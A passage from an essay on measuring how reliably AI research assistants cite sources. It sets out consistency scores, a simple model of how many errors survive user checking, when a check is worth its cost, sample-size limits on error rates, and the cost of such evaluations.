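The consistency score for a question is 1 if the assistant always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two assistants each answer ten questions five times, and a run succeeds if it contains no serious citation error. The first assistant always succeeds on eight questions and always fails on two. The second succeeds in four of the five runs on every question. Both succeed 80 percent of the time, but the first has an average consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. Users can learn which questions the first assistant gets wrong, while the second can fail on any of them.

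A reasonable start would be to run each question five times over several days, with some changes of wording. Evaluators should report the average error rate and the share of questions with no serious errors in any run. They should keep most of their questions private so that developers can't tune an assistant to them. Google, for example, has released only about a fifth of its prompts.

### Adding the user

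To estimate how many errors reach publication, let *e* be the share of the assistant's claims that are wrong, *c* the share of claims the user checks, and *d* the chance that a check catches an error. Checking then removes a share *cd* of the errors, which leaves

published errors per claim = *e*(1 − *cd*).

The following figures are invented:

| | Error rate (*e*) | Share checked (*c*) | Chance of catching an error (*d*) | Errors left per 100 claims |
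|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older assistant | 20% | 80% | 90% | 5.6 |
| Better assistant | 8% | 20% | 90% | 6.6 |

To get back to 5.6, the better assistant's user would have to check a third of the claims.

The formula assumes that users are as likely to check a right claim as a wrong one, and that every error is equally easy to catch. The first assumption roughly matches what Yazan and colleagues observed, since people in their experiment were not measurably more likely to check wrong answers. The second is less realistic, because an extended claim is harder to spot than a dead link.

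Accurate flags help users catch more errors with the same number of checks, because the checks are no longer independent of where the errors are. Suppose the better assistant flags 15 of every 100 claims, including six of the eight that are wrong. A user who still makes 20 checks, on the 15 flagged claims and five others, will catch about 5.5 errors on average. That leaves 2.5 errors uncaught, compared with 6.6 without the flags.

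Poor flags can do harm if they replace other checks. Suppose the 15 flags include only two of the eight errors. A user who previously checked half of all claims, and now checks only the flagged ones, leaves 6.2 errors instead of 4.4. An evaluation should therefore report what share of errors the flags catch, and the test errors should be as hard to spot as real ones.

An evaluation should also report how many claims the assistant flags, since each flag makes work for the user. When Goo and colleagues set their software to catch 90 percent of unsupported citations, it flagged between 0.8 and 9.5 percent of cited sentences, depending on the model and system.

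### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *L* the loss from publishing the error and *k* the cost of the check, the user should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose a check takes three minutes and catches 90 percent of errors. If a published error would lead to ten hours of corrections and complaints, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 3 / (0.9 × 600), or about 0.6 percent. If the error would take only 20 minutes to deal with, the threshold rises to about 17 percent. In the example with accurate flags, 40 percent of flagged claims and about 2 percent of the others were wrong. The user should therefore check every claim where an error would take ten hours to deal with, but only the flagged claims where it would take 20 minutes.

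The loss from an error is hard to estimate, and much of it may fall on other people. A false quotation also harms the person misquoted, so a journalist who considers only the harm to the newsroom will check too few quotations. Professional rules can require checking without such an estimate. The Ninth Circuit expects a lawyer to read every authority in a brief, however unlikely an error may be.

An organization that can't check everything may want to estimate *e* from a sample. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

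95 percent upper limit ≈ 3/*n*.

After 20 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 15 percent. That limit falls to 3 percent after 100 clean checks and 1 percent after 300. One error in *n* checks raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*. An evaluator would need about 3,000 clean checks to confirm the 99.9 percent faithfulness that the instrument model requires.

The limit holds only if the citations are a random sample from the kind of work the organization plans to do and the checks catch every error. If the checks catch only 90 percent of errors, 100 checks that find no errors give an upper limit of about 3.3 percent. Citations from one report may share a cause of error, so an evaluator learns more from 100 citations drawn from 100 reports than from 100 drawn from two.

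### Time to verify

An assistant can also help by making its errors faster to find, so evaluations should measure how long users take to verify a claim. The EBU report mentions the time it takes to disentangle and check the claims in an answer, but the study did not time anyone. A test should time users from when they begin checking a claim until they reach a decision. If they can't reach one, for example because they can't find the figure anywhere, the test should count that as a failed check rather than drop it from the average.

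Time means little without the catch rate. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people worked fastest with an AI explanation but also missed the most errors. Combining the times with the estimated catch rates, a person working steadily would catch about 17 errors an hour with the full article, 26 with the selected passages and 17 with the explanation. (These are rough figures, because the published times cover only correct judgments and the researchers had made about 30 percent of the details wrong.)

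A satisfaction survey would have favored the explanation, even though that design let the most errors through. People gave it the highest average rating for usefulness, 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for the passages and 4.1 for the full article. Their trust in the AI that had extracted the details was also highest when they saw the explanation.

### Cost, professions and users' habits

These tests would take a lot of work. In the EBU study, 271 journalists reviewed 3,062 answers, and project teams then rechecked every significant issue. The EBU wants a faster method that it can run more often, because developers had already updated several of the assistants by the time it published the results.

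Sampling keeps the workload manageable. If 100 questions are run five times each and every answer has 20 citations, checking all 10,000 citations at three minutes each would take 500 hours. Checking three random citations per answer would take 75 hours. Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from deep research systems for the same reason. Software can still test every link and quotation. Professional bodies could also share the work, as the 22 broadcasters did, and repeat a smaller set of questions after each major update.

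Another objection is that professions need different things. The toolkit counts a paywalled source as hard to check, which makes sense for the public but not for a scholar with library access. A lawyer needs the exact page and must know whether a later court has overturned the decision. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of AI agents can change with the tasks, their difficulty and the judge. One overall ranking would therefore be unreliable, but lawyers, scholars and journalists could still share most of the tests and add questions and weights of their own. The EBU study similarly had 30 questions that every broadcaster used, and let each add its own on local subjects.

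Developers may also fairly object that they can't control whether users check claims (*c*), which depends heavily on deadlines, editors and employers. But they choose what users see when checking, and that affects how many errors users catch (*d*). If an assistant has an error rate of 8 percent and users check half its claims, the catch rates estimated from the CSIRO experiment (81 percent with passages, 40 percent with AI explanations) imply that 4.8 errors per 100 claims would remain with passages and 6.4 with explanations.

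An evaluator can hold *c* constant by asking randomly assigned professionals to check the same share of each assistant's claims. Differences in the remaining errors would then be due to the assistants rather than their usual users' habits. The developer should be responsible for *e*, *d* and the time each check takes. An employer can record how much its own staff check, put that figure into the formula, and use the result to decide whether to choose a different assistant or give staff more time to check.
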